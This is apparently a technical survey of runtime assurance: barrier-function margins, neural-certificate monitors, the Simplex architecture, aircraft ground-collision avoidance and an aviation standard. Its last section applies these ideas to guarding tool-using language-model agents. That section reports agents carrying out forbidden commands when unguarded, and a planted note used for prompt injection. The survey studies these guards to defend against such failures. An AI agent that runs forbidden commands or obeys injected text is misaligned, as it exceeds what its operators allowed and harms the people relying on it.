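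For the car, w is an error of up to 1 m/s² in the acceleration. The original h cannot meet the stricter condition at its boundary, because even full braking gives dh/dt = −v/5 when w = 1. Engineers therefore have to replace it with d − 2 − v²/8, which never decreases during full braking as long as the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s².

The new function requires an extra gap of v²/40, which is 2.5 metres at 10 m/s, 10 metres at 20 m/s and 22.5 metres at 30 m/s. On a dry road, a car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking at the new boundary stops 12 metres from the obstacle instead of 2.

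### Input-to-state safety

Engineers can also accept a small violation and bound its size. Xu and colleagues showed that under a small enough disturbance, the state approaches a region slightly larger than the intended one, and this larger region grows with the disturbance. *Input-to-state safety* lets the designer control this growth.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, add a disturbance of size at most δ to the input and strengthen the barrier condition:

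dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + s²/ε

Here dh/dt is the rate predicted without the disturbance, s is the size of the change in dh/dt per unit of input, and ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. The disturbance can lower dh/dt by at most s·δ. The extra term offsets part of this, leaving a shortfall of s·δ − s²/ε, which is never more than εδ²/4. With α(h) = γh, a machine that starts in the region therefore always keeps

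h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ)

A smaller ε gives a tighter guarantee but makes the filter intervene more. Alan and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum whose h is 1 at the centre of the intended region and 0 at its edge. With δ = 0.75, γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.15, h stays above about −0.1, so the pendulum stays within a region about 5% wider in every direction than the intended one. In their simulation, the pendulum left the intended region under a standard filter but stayed inside it under the filter with the extra term.

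A constant ε also restricts the pendulum when it is far from the edge. Alan and colleagues therefore set ε to 0.5·e^(12h), so that it grows with h. The bound is still about −0.1, but the extra term almost disappears near the centre, and the pendulum can move closer to the edge.

They also tested the method on a full-size truck without a trailer, which had to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The truck's braking system did not respond exactly as modelled, and with the standard filter the truck got too close when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The researchers measured the mismatch and used it to choose the extra term. The truck then braked earlier and kept a safe distance.

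The method works only if the machine has control effort to spare, because the theorem assumes unlimited inputs. At h = 0 the braking car is already using its full 5 m/s², so no choice of ε helps it on the wet road. The guarantee also permits small violations of the original requirement. If the gap could end up 0.3 metres too short, engineers can design for a gap of 2.3 metres to keep it at least 2 metres.

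### How far the backup trajectory can stray

For most machines, nobody has a formula as simple as v²/8, and the switching rule has to simulate the backup instead. A disturbance makes the real trajectory drift away from the simulated one. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, bound the drift after τ seconds by

(ξ/L)·(e^(Lτ) − 1)

where ξ is the largest rate at which the disturbance can change the state, and L limits how quickly nearby trajectories separate under the backup. The simulated trajectory must clear every safety limit by this distance, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the limit, and must end inside the end set with a similar margin. The backup also has to keep the machine in the end set despite the disturbance.

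The bound holds for many kinds of machine, but it can be very loose. For the car, ξ = 1 and L = 1:

| Time spent braking | Drift allowed by the bound | Largest possible error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.7 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 s | 6.4 m | 2.0 m |
| 3 s | 19.1 m | 4.5 m |
| 4 s | 53.6 m | 8.0 m |

Without disturbances, a longer prediction can only enlarge the protected region, but with this bound the region first grows and then shrinks as the prediction gets longer, because the margin grows exponentially with time.

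If a backup pulls nearby trajectories together at rate k, the drift is at most (ξ/k)·(1 − e^(−kτ)), which never exceeds ξ/k. Van Wijk and colleagues used this tighter bound for a simulated spacecraft that had to rotate at no more than 1 radian per second, with disturbances of up to 0.1 radians per second squared. The spacecraft exceeded the limit several times with the standard backup barrier but never with the robust version. The robust version needs almost no extra computation during operation, because engineers can calculate the drift bound in advance.

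Abate and Coogan instead calculate a box that contains every state the disturbed machine could reach. They need only one simulation, which tracks two opposite corners of the box. For the car, the box gives the exact error of 8 metres after 4 seconds, because the worst case is braking at 4 m/s² throughout.

Their test simulated three vehicles that had to stay within 8 units of their neighbours. The safety filter kept them within this limit, but each optimisation took 0.54 seconds on average, and the simulation advanced in steps of 0.01 seconds. The filter would have to run more than 50 times faster to finish within one step. A switching rule could avoid the optimisation, since it only has to check whether the box ends up inside the backup's proven region.

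In both methods, the filter's optimisation may have no solution in some states. The backup then takes over, and the safety guarantee still holds.

### Errors in the measured state

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that robust barrier functions usually still assume that the controller knows the true state. If the measurements are wrong, a backup that could have saved the machine may take over too late.

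Suppose the car's sensors can overstate the gap by 1 metre and understate the speed by 0.5 m/s. Writing d̂ and v̂ for the readings, the lowest possible value of h is

(d̂ − 1) − 2 − (v̂ + 0.5)²/10

For readings of 45.96 metres and 20.4 m/s, this is −0.72, although the readings themselves give 2.34. The switching rule must therefore act one control period earlier than in the original example.

A safety filter has to find one input that is safe for every state consistent with the measurement. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) does this by subtracting a margin of the form a + b·|u| from the predicted dh/dt. The margin depends on the input because a measurement error also makes the input's effect uncertain. For the car, braking changes h at a rate of (v/5)·|u|, so a speed error of 0.5 m/s makes this rate uncertain by 0.1·|u|.

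Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined this condition with backup trajectories in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera.

An error in the present state also affects the prediction, because the simulation starts from the wrong place and the backup reacts to the wrong state. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, bound the resulting drift by

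(present error)·e^((L_f + L_g·ū)·τ)

where L_f and L_g measure how sensitive the dynamics are to the state, and ū is the largest input the backup uses. If the estimated trajectory clears every limit by the corresponding margin, some input within the machine's limits keeps the true state safe.

This bound can be loose too. The car's sensor errors combine to 1.12, for which the formula gives an error bound of 61 metres after 4 seconds of braking. The true error in the predicted gap is at most 3 metres, because the initial error is at most 1 metre and the speed error of up to 0.5 m/s adds at most 2 metres over 4 seconds.

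The method also favours backups that react gently. If a backup changes its braking by 2 m/s² for every metre of error in the estimated gap, half a metre of error has the same effect as a disturbance of 1 m/s². The proof assumes that the dynamics are otherwise exact, so a wet road would need a further margin.

### Delays

Computing a decision and applying the brakes both take time. Suppose they take 0.25 seconds in total, during which the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s². If the car starts at 20 m/s, it travels 5.06 metres and reaches 20.5 m/s before it begins to brake. The switching rule should therefore use the value of h for the state the car will be in when the brakes take effect.

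The margins for delay, sensor errors and weak brakes add up quickly:

| What the margin allows for | Measured gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.0 m |
| Sensor errors of 1 m and 0.5 m/s | 45.0 m |
| A delay of 0.25 s while accelerating at 2 m/s² | 49.1 m |
| Brakes that deliver only 4 m/s² | 52.0 m |
| All of these together | 63.3 m |

Allowing for everything at once adds 21.3 metres, slightly more than the sum of the separate margins. The delay and the speed error both make the car start braking at a higher speed, and that extra speed adds more to the stopping distance when the brakes are weak.

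*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) treats delays, air drag and other unmodelled effects in a truck as a single disturbance to the input. This suits a filter that changes its command gradually, but in a hand-over from 2 m/s² of acceleration to 5 m/s² of braking, the disturbance would be 7 m/s² for as long as the delay lasts.

The delay allowance has to cover the slowest decision. Jäger and colleagues found with their delivery robot that this can take far longer than the average decision, a difference they say needs further investigation. They also suggest including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline proof, which could replace the prediction time they chose by experiment.

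### Where the bounds come from

All these margins depend on numbers such as 4 m/s² or 0.5 m/s, which engineers usually get from measurements, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what those measurements can support.

A *worst-case guarantee* covers every disturbance within a bound. For example, if the brakes always deliver at least 4 m/s² and the car starts in the region corresponding to that bound, it keeps a safe distance on every drive. The guarantee does not cover a road where the brakes deliver only 3.9 m/s².

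A *probabilistic guarantee* limits how often a failure can happen. If the brakes provide less than 4 m/s² of deceleration on one wet drive in 10,000, weak brakes cause a violation on at most one wet drive in 10,000. Such a guarantee requires knowing the probabilities, or at least an upper bound on them.

A *confidence-based guarantee* accounts for the limited amount of test data. Suppose engineers test 300 independent stops on wet roads and the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² every time. If the brakes fell short of that on 1% or more of such stops, the probability of this result would be less than 5%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on roads like the ones they tested. A worst-case proof that takes its bound from these tests cannot offer more assurance about real roads than the tests do.

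### Verifying a neural barrier function during operation

When a machine has many state variables, engineers may train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. Training penalises the network at sampled states where it breaks the barrier condition. Even if the penalty falls to zero, the network may still break the condition between the samples, so safety isn't proven until someone verifies that the condition holds there too.

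Checking the network at every state becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 100 points in each direction has a trillion points in six dimensions, while 100 points are enough to cover a single path at a similar spacing. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore verify the network only near the machine's current state.

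Their networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The state space therefore divides into regions in which the same neurons are active, and the network is linear within each one. At every step, the monitor does the following:

1. It calculates a set containing every state the machine could reach within a fixed time, using only the limits on the inputs.
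2. If this set contains no unsafe state, the machine continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe state for a point where the barrier function is zero.
4. It checks the barrier condition in the linear region around that point, and then in neighbouring regions that the machine could reach.
5. If any check fails, it raises a warning, and the backup can take over.

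The look-ahead must cover the time the backup needs plus two observation periods, and each check must finish within one period. For a car that needs 4 seconds to stop and takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must look 4.2 seconds ahead. A positive result then guarantees that, even in the worst case, the barrier condition will hold along the car's path for at least the next 4 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a six-variable simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to check a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds to check one with four layers. It had not finished checking a network with eight layers of 16 neurons after two hours. The online monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for every network, well within the 100-millisecond control period.

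The conventional verifier had already found a network with 16 layers to be faulty. Over 323 runs with this network, the number of warnings depended strongly on how far ahead the monitor looked:

| Look-ahead | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 |
| 8 s | 31 |
| 12 s | 68 |
| 16 s | 124 |
| 20 s | 181 |

With a short look-ahead, a faulty network can still be good enough for the states the machine is about to visit. A longer look-ahead finds more faults, but some may be in states the machine would never have reached.

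Near the boundary of the protected region, the monitor may have to check many linear regions, which takes longer. The guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time, so an average check time of 16 milliseconds does not establish it. The monitor also calculates the reachable states from a model of the machine. If that model assumes dry-road braking, the monitor will miss the danger on a wet road.

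### Monitoring a barrier function statistically

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, check a learned barrier function against the machine's observed behaviour, without a model of its dynamics. Their barrier function B suits machines with random disturbances. It is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most B's starting value. For example, a machine that starts with B = 0.03 has at least a 97% chance of staying safe.

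A changed environment or poor training can make B rise on average, and the probabilistic guarantee then no longer holds. The monitor looks for such a rise by keeping a score that starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ·(new B − old B)

It sets λ from the recent trend in B before the new value arrives, and sets it to zero if B has been falling. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the score by 1.1.

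If B is valid, the expected score never exceeds 1, and Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the score ever reaching 20 to 5%. An alarm set at 20 therefore raises a false alarm with probability at most 5% per run, no matter when the run stops. Over many runs, false alarms can add up unless engineers raise the threshold.

This guarantee is confidence-based and covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it, so only experiments can show how well the monitor detects real faults. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid barrier functions, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9%. With a badly trained barrier function, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states. A simpler monitor, which raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value, had an alarm rate above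 5% for only 24% of them.

The monitor can raise an alarm when the machine is not about to become unsafe. In a test where the environment changed partway through, it raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run left the safe set. With the badly trained barrier function, 43% of runs left the safe set without intervention. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so the monitor missed more than half of the dangerous runs or caught them too late.

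The researchers also tested a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that takes camera images and instructions as input. They injected faults such as rotated commands or a constant push, and locked the arm's joints when the monitor raised an alarm. With this response, the arm left its workspace in 19 of 180 runs, down from 83. The share of completed tasks fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

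For these runs, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early on to detect faults sooner. This raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, the arm left its workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

Many of the remaining failures happened too quickly for the monitor to catch. In some runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the score reached the threshold. The monitor also does not check whether the backup can still recover when the alarm comes. A car would therefore still need a hand-over rule with margins for weak brakes and sensor errors. It could slow down and increase those margins in response to the statistical alarm.

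## Testing the assembled system and learning from systems in use

Hobbs and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts or rejects a finished system should first ask whether it needs to switch controllers at all. A second controller and a switching rule add cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. The group advises against adding them if a simple controller meets the requirements or engineers can fully verify the optimal controller.

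### Evidence to ask for

If the machine does need a hand-over, the reviewer should ask for:

- The formula, with example signals that satisfy and violate it, and a list of hazards it leaves out. For the braking car, the list includes the vehicle behind.
- The proof of the backup, the region it covers, and the speeds, loads and road surfaces for which engineers have compared the model with the real machine.
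- The assumptions behind the switching rule, such as the longest delay, the largest sensor errors and the weakest brakes, with a source for each number.
- The worst-case computation time, not just the average, on the machine's own processor while its other programs are running.
- Tests of the hand-over itself.

The hand-over may never happen in ordinary operation, so testers have to force it. In Damare and colleagues' performance runs on the microgrid, for instance, the switching rule never triggered. Testers can start each test close to the boundary and replace the optimal controller in turn with one that always accelerates, one that sends nothing and one that keeps repeating its last command. They should also feed the system bad measurements. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a jet whose backup must not respond to a failed navigation unit by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling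 it into the ground.

Components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose the supplier guarantees that the sensor measures the gap to an obstacle to within 2 metres, but the switching rule assumes an error of at most 1 metre. The car can then stop too close to the obstacle even though both parts work as specified. Hobbs and colleagues describe catching such mismatches by writing down what each component assumes and guarantees, then checking that the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next.

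### NASA's machine-checked model

A computer can check the argument that joins the components. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, modelled the Simplex architecture in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In their model, a monitor tests a condition M at least once every τ seconds. The optimal controller may run while M holds, and the backup takes over when a test finds M false. S is the safety requirement, and G is a condition from which the backup can keep the machine safe. They proved that S always holds if:

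1. S holds at the start, and so does M or G.
2. From any safe state, running the optimal controller with these tests keeps S true and always leaves M or G true.
3. From any state where G holds, the backup keeps S true for as long as it runs.

The theorem holds whatever is inside the optimal controller, so the controller can be a neural network. However, engineers can rarely prove the second condition without some limit on what the controller can do to the machine between tests. In the published example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. The proof assumes only that the optimal controller's acceleration is positive and never exceeds a limit A. A weak engine could enforce that limit whatever the network commands.

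Slagel and colleagues found the longest safe interval between tests while working on the proof. If the vehicle has 100 metres of road and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², the interval is 4.47 seconds. In that time, a vehicle accelerating fully from rest travels 50 metres and reaches 22.4 m/s, and it then needs the other 50 metres to brake to a stop.

The implementer still has to choose M and G, prove the three conditions for the real machine, and make sure the tests run on time. The model doesn't include sensor errors, and Slagel and colleagues don't address the difficulties of industrial deployment. A requirement with a deadline also needs a clock in the state, as in Maderbacher and colleagues' method.

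*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a follow-up by Slagel, White and colleagues, adds a rule that control may be handed back only where M holds. They applied it to drones that follow another drone, pass an oncoming one or stay inside a cylinder of airspace. In the cylinder example, the backup takes over in an outer ring, which must be at least as wide as the distance flown between tests plus twice the turning radius. At 20 m/s, with a test every half second and a turning radius of 50 metres, the minimum width is 110 metres.

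Checking a few numbers by hand is still worthwhile, because some of the printed formulas appear to be wrong. The threshold in the wall example subtracts a time from a speed, which gives the right answer only when A = 1. For the vehicle above, this threshold would let the optimal controller keep control for up to 160 metres, although the vehicle has to stop within 100 metres.

The drone-following formula has a similar problem. Suppose the follower flies at 15 m/s and the leader at 5 m/s, the follower can brake at 2 m/s², and the monitor tests once a second. The follower can gain 10 metres before the next test and another 25 while slowing to the leader's speed, so it needs 35 metres beyond the minimum separation. The printed formula gives only 24 metres, and its result shrinks as the tests become less frequent. The files that PVS checked may contain different expressions, but an engineer who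 copied these thresholds from the papers would build an unsafe system.

### Two deep-learning systems

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two physical systems with neural networks as optimal controllers. In each, the network and the backup shared one chip, but a hypervisor (software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines) kept them apart. The backup, the switching rule and the motor commands were all on the protected side, so the network could not reach the motors directly.

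The first system balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. Its network had only 769 parameters, and the researchers trained it in simulation. The backup was a linear controller with an ellipsoid as its protected region. The index xᵀPx is 0 at rest and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The system switched to the backup when the index reached 1 or the network's output was late, and it switched back to the network when the index fell to 0.1. In the published run, someone pushed the pendulum hard, the backup steadied it, and the network regained control.

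Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their switching rule did not predict the state one period ahead. They left out the prediction because computing time was limited, and relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true recoverable region. To check this, they simulated recoveries from points on the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no failures, though they note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

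The timing was also tight. The slowest of 10,000 sampled exchanges with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, and the control period was 4 milliseconds. Even if the samples were independent, 10,000 without a miss would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 misses in 10,000, or one every 13 seconds at 250 periods per second. The check for late output limits the harm by switching to the backup when the network misses a deadline.

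The second system was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. Its switching rule used distances measured by a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the rule first capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. The researchers chose the distance for each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor.

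The rover stopped in time when driven towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. When a cardboard box was thrown in front of it, the rule triggered a stop command within 100 milliseconds. The rover also finished the course during a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, with the rule limiting its speed in the bends.

The distances at the sides are harder to accept. Nesti and colleagues kept them short because longer ones would have caused needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justify this by saying that the network cannot command more than 1 m/s, but that makes the safety argument depend on the untrusted part of the system. The simulated attack removed that limit. Nothing went wrong in that run, but the study reports individual runs and gives no failure rate.

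### Ground-collision avoidance

American fighter jets have for years used a hand-over system in which the optimal controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the jet would follow if a recovery began immediately. In the F-16, the recovery is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, says the system uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path would enter a safety buffer above the terrain, and returns control once the jet is clear.

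Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the system took over and brought the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The trigger closely resembles the score of a predicted backup trajectory for "always stay above the terrain buffer", but its designers built it by hand from what they knew about the jet and its pilots rather than deriving it from an STL formula. The rover's distances were also set by hand, and the pendulum's ellipsoid came from a stability calculation. These systems are therefore good evidence for the hand-over, but much weaker evidence for deriving barrier functions from temporal logic.

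Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22 incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot pulled up after hearing a warning, so the automatic system did not take control.

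AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working jet into the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes 98% as a design target based on past accidents. The number of saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because the calculation also requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The F-16 version of the software was still being expanded and upgraded in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

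### Limiting nuisance activations

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Because of it, the automatic recovery stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. The jet has no automatic protection in these cases, so a reviewer should list them with the formula's other omissions.

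In 1995, researchers ran flight tests to decide how early a recovery could begin. Pilots dived towards the ground, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit, and rated the timing and their anxiety. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery could begin at most 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would just clear the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so a recovery within this limit does not count as a nuisance.

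Engineers could use a similar limit to judge whether the braking car's safety margins are tolerable. At 20 m/s, the car travels 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, which would cover the 21.3 metres it needs for delay, sensor errors and weak brakes. But drivers may be less tolerant than fighter pilots, so the limit would have to come from tests with drivers.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that the recovery resembled what they would do themselves, and that two arrows on the display moved together as an activation approached. Lyons and colleagues caution that the arrows could encourage some pilots to fly closer to the ground. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

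A version for light aircraft does badly on this measure. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's design for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It prevented a collision 98.5% of the time in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. They then replayed position data from more than 8,000 real flights, and in over 30% of them the system would have intervened without need, especially near airports. Some of these flights included touch-and-go landings or practice for emergency landings, in which pilots approach the ground on purpose. They conclude that this version needs further tuning.

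### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM International publishes F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of aircraft functions that are too complex to certify in the usual way. The 2017 edition was for unmanned aircraft, while the title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft in general. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why learned components need it. Aviation's software rules require evidence that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else, and nobody can trace a neural network's code back to requirements. F3269 therefore relies on monitors and a safe backup to contain unexpected behaviour.

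Cofer says the goal is for the FAA to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a drone maker could update the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. That was a goal in 2020, so a reviewer should not treat compliance with F3269 as FAA approval.

The standard's architecture allows several recovery functions, such as one each for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two may be needed at once, and a climb away from the ground could lead towards another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues say the best way to design for this is still under research.

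Cofer also asks whether the monitors and the backup are really easier to verify than the network. In a demonstration, a network steered a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The monitors needed their own estimate of the aircraft's position to judge whether it was drifting off the centre line. This estimate came from satellite navigation, conventional image processing or inertial sensors, and the system needed a rule for choosing among them. Cofer deliberately trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened when it went wrong. They could slow the aircraft before stopping it, which gave the estimates time to improve and avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. All this is conventional software that engineers know how to verify, but there is far more of it to verify than a single threshold.

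### Finding failures in the logs

Auto GCAS has to record data about every activation. A system with a barrier function should also log h, the commands from both controllers, the controller in charge and the computation time in every control period. The main failures then leave recognisable traces:

| Failure | What the log shows | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent interventions | The backup is in control for a large share of the time | If recoveries end with plenty of room, the region or the margins may be too cautious; if not, the optimal controller is working too close to the boundary |
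| Oscillation | Control changes back and forth within seconds | The difference between the hand-over and hand-back thresholds |
| Late trigger | The backup's first command comes more than one period after a failed check, or the recovery ends with less room than predicted | Delays, sensor errors and the braking model |
| Infeasible optimisation | The filter's solver finds no solution or runs out of time | Whether the backup took over in the same period, and whether the barrier respects the input limits |
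| Backup started outside its region | h is already negative at the backup's first command | The starting state and any path by which control can change without a check |

Starting the backup outside its region counts as a failure even if the machine is unharmed, because the proof did not cover that recovery.

The logged h comes from the same sensors and model as the switching decision, so it can contain the same errors. On the wet road, the braking car's log would show a positive h when the backup took over, followed by a collision. Engineers can find such errors earlier by comparing the car's measured distance from the obstacle after each test stop with the predicted distance.

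## Whether the method extends to general-purpose AI agents

A short list of numbers can describe the state of each machine in the earlier sections. Many AI systems now act through software instead. A *tool-using agent* is a language model that receives a goal in ordinary language, issues a command such as reading a file or making a payment, receives the result and chooses its next command. Nobody can verify the language model, so it naturally fits the role of the optimal controller.

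A hand-over for such an agent needs the same four things as a hand-over for a car:

- a state that the system can measure
- a model of how each action changes the state
- a formal requirement
- a backup that is safe from every state in which the system may call it

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its order records from an old server to a new one. The agent has to close the shop, copy the records, check the copy, connect the website to the new server, reopen the shop and delete the old records. The owner sets two rules: the old records must survive until the check succeeds, and the shop must never stay closed for more than 30 minutes.

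### A barrier function for the move

This task can meet all four needs. The state records whether the shop is open, how many minutes c it has been closed, whether the old records are intact and whether the copy has passed its check. The backup is a tested script that reconnects the website to the old server and reopens the shop, which takes at most r minutes. While the shop is closed and the old records are intact, a barrier function for the 30-minute rule is

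h = 30 − c − r

Suppose the shop has been closed for 22 minutes and the script takes 6, so h = 2. The agent proposes a copy command that runs for 5 minutes and cannot be interrupted. Running it would lower h to −3, so the switching rule rejects the command and runs the script, and the shop reopens with 2 minutes to spare.

The agent differs from the car in two ways. First, its control period is as long as the longest command, so the system needs a time limit for every command it allows. Second, the car's h falls gradually as the car approaches the obstacle, but one delete command can make the script useless even when h is 20. The rule must therefore check what each command would do before the command runs, and a reward that falls as h nears zero would not teach the agent to avoid deleting the records too early.

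### Measuring the state and checking commands

The state must come from a source the agent cannot alter. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reads the relevant database and its own log of past events before each command. It does not treat text that the agent reads or writes as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has approved a refund has no effect. For the shop, the guard would have to compare the two sets of records itself instead of accepting the agent's report.

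LeanGuard's rules are temporal-logic formulas about the past, such as "this happened earlier" or "this has held since that event". The deletion rule fits this form well because it allows the command only if the check has succeeded and nobody has changed the records since. The guard is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard allows a command only when the formulas permit it.

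Sometimes nobody knows whether a command took effect, for example because the connection dropped just after the agent sent it. LeanGuard counts a single-use operation as used as soon as it is sent, and does not retry it automatically. In the shop's case, the switching rule should treat the old records as gone until a check confirms that they still exist.

Sankar and colleagues tested five language models on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden commands without the guard and none with it. When the guard explained each refusal, the share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

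In a separate set of attack tests, the guard cut the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which the prompt contains malicious instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%. However, the agents had read-only permission in these tests, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changing anything, the agents' legitimate success rate stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

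The proof assumes that every consequential command passes through the guard and that the guard reads the database correctly. The guard must also be able to predict what each command can do. LeanGuard blocks general shell commands because they can run almost any program, so it cannot predict their effects. This seriously restricts a general-purpose agent, since much of its usefulness may come from writing and running its own programs.

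### Requirements that a gate cannot enforce

A gate that only allows or blocks commands cannot enforce every requirement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. The gate needs only a log to enforce a daily limit on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because a program has to judge what counts as personal information and will sometimes be wrong.

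No such gate can properly enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," because it cannot make the agent send the confirmation after allowing a payment, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed. The shop's 30-minute rule has a deadline, so a monitor can at least detect a violation. But a gate could only refuse to let the agent close the shop and could not reopen it, so enforcing the rule during the move requires a backup that can take actions itself.

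Ray's theorem also assumes a blocked command has no external effect, and it leaves out delays and retries. In the shop, however, every blocked command uses up some of the 30 minutes.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose the agent stops after the shop has been closed for 10 minutes. It has broken no rule yet, but the shop stays closed, and 20 minutes later the closure violates the requirement. Handing the task to a person helps only if that person starts the 6-minute script within the next 14 minutes, so someone who is asleep is not a safe backup.

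Undoing the work can also do harm. Suppose the shop has reopened on the new server and taken 50 orders. Running the script now would reconnect the website to the old records, which do not contain those orders. The script is therefore a safe backup only until the shop reopens. After that, it is better to leave everything alone. Engineers must work out a recoverable region for a software backup, just as they do for a brake.

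The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists practical measures including dry runs, doing a task in stages, requiring approval for irreversible actions, and *compensating actions*, which offset an earlier action instead of undoing it. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but nothing can reverse the disclosure once a recipient has read a confidential email. Staging is often the most useful of these measures because it can make stopping safe. If the agent copies most of the records while the shop is still open, it can stop at any point during the copying without harm, and the shop has to close only for the last few changes.

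Blocking a command can also leave an agent with no way to continue. *APPA* (2026), a system that tracks where an agent's data came from, responds to a failed check by offering possible remedies, such as adding a missing step or reading untrusted data in an isolated place. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make blocked commands acceptable. They found a provably acceptable version for 88 of the 252 commands that were blocked because of their details. They ran this search after the tests, so the agents never used the results.

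Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full hand-over in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained a small language model to estimate the lowest safety margin that would follow if an agent carried out its proposed action and a fallback policy then acted as well as it could to avoid failure. If the estimate is positive, the agent keeps control. Otherwise, the fallback acts. The estimate resembles the score of a predicted backup trajectory, except that the system learns both the score and the backup, with no formal guarantee for either.

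In simulated driving, the fallback reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it had control throughout. Another guard, which could only stop the agent it protected, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. Pandya and colleagues point out that a real car would still be moving at that point.

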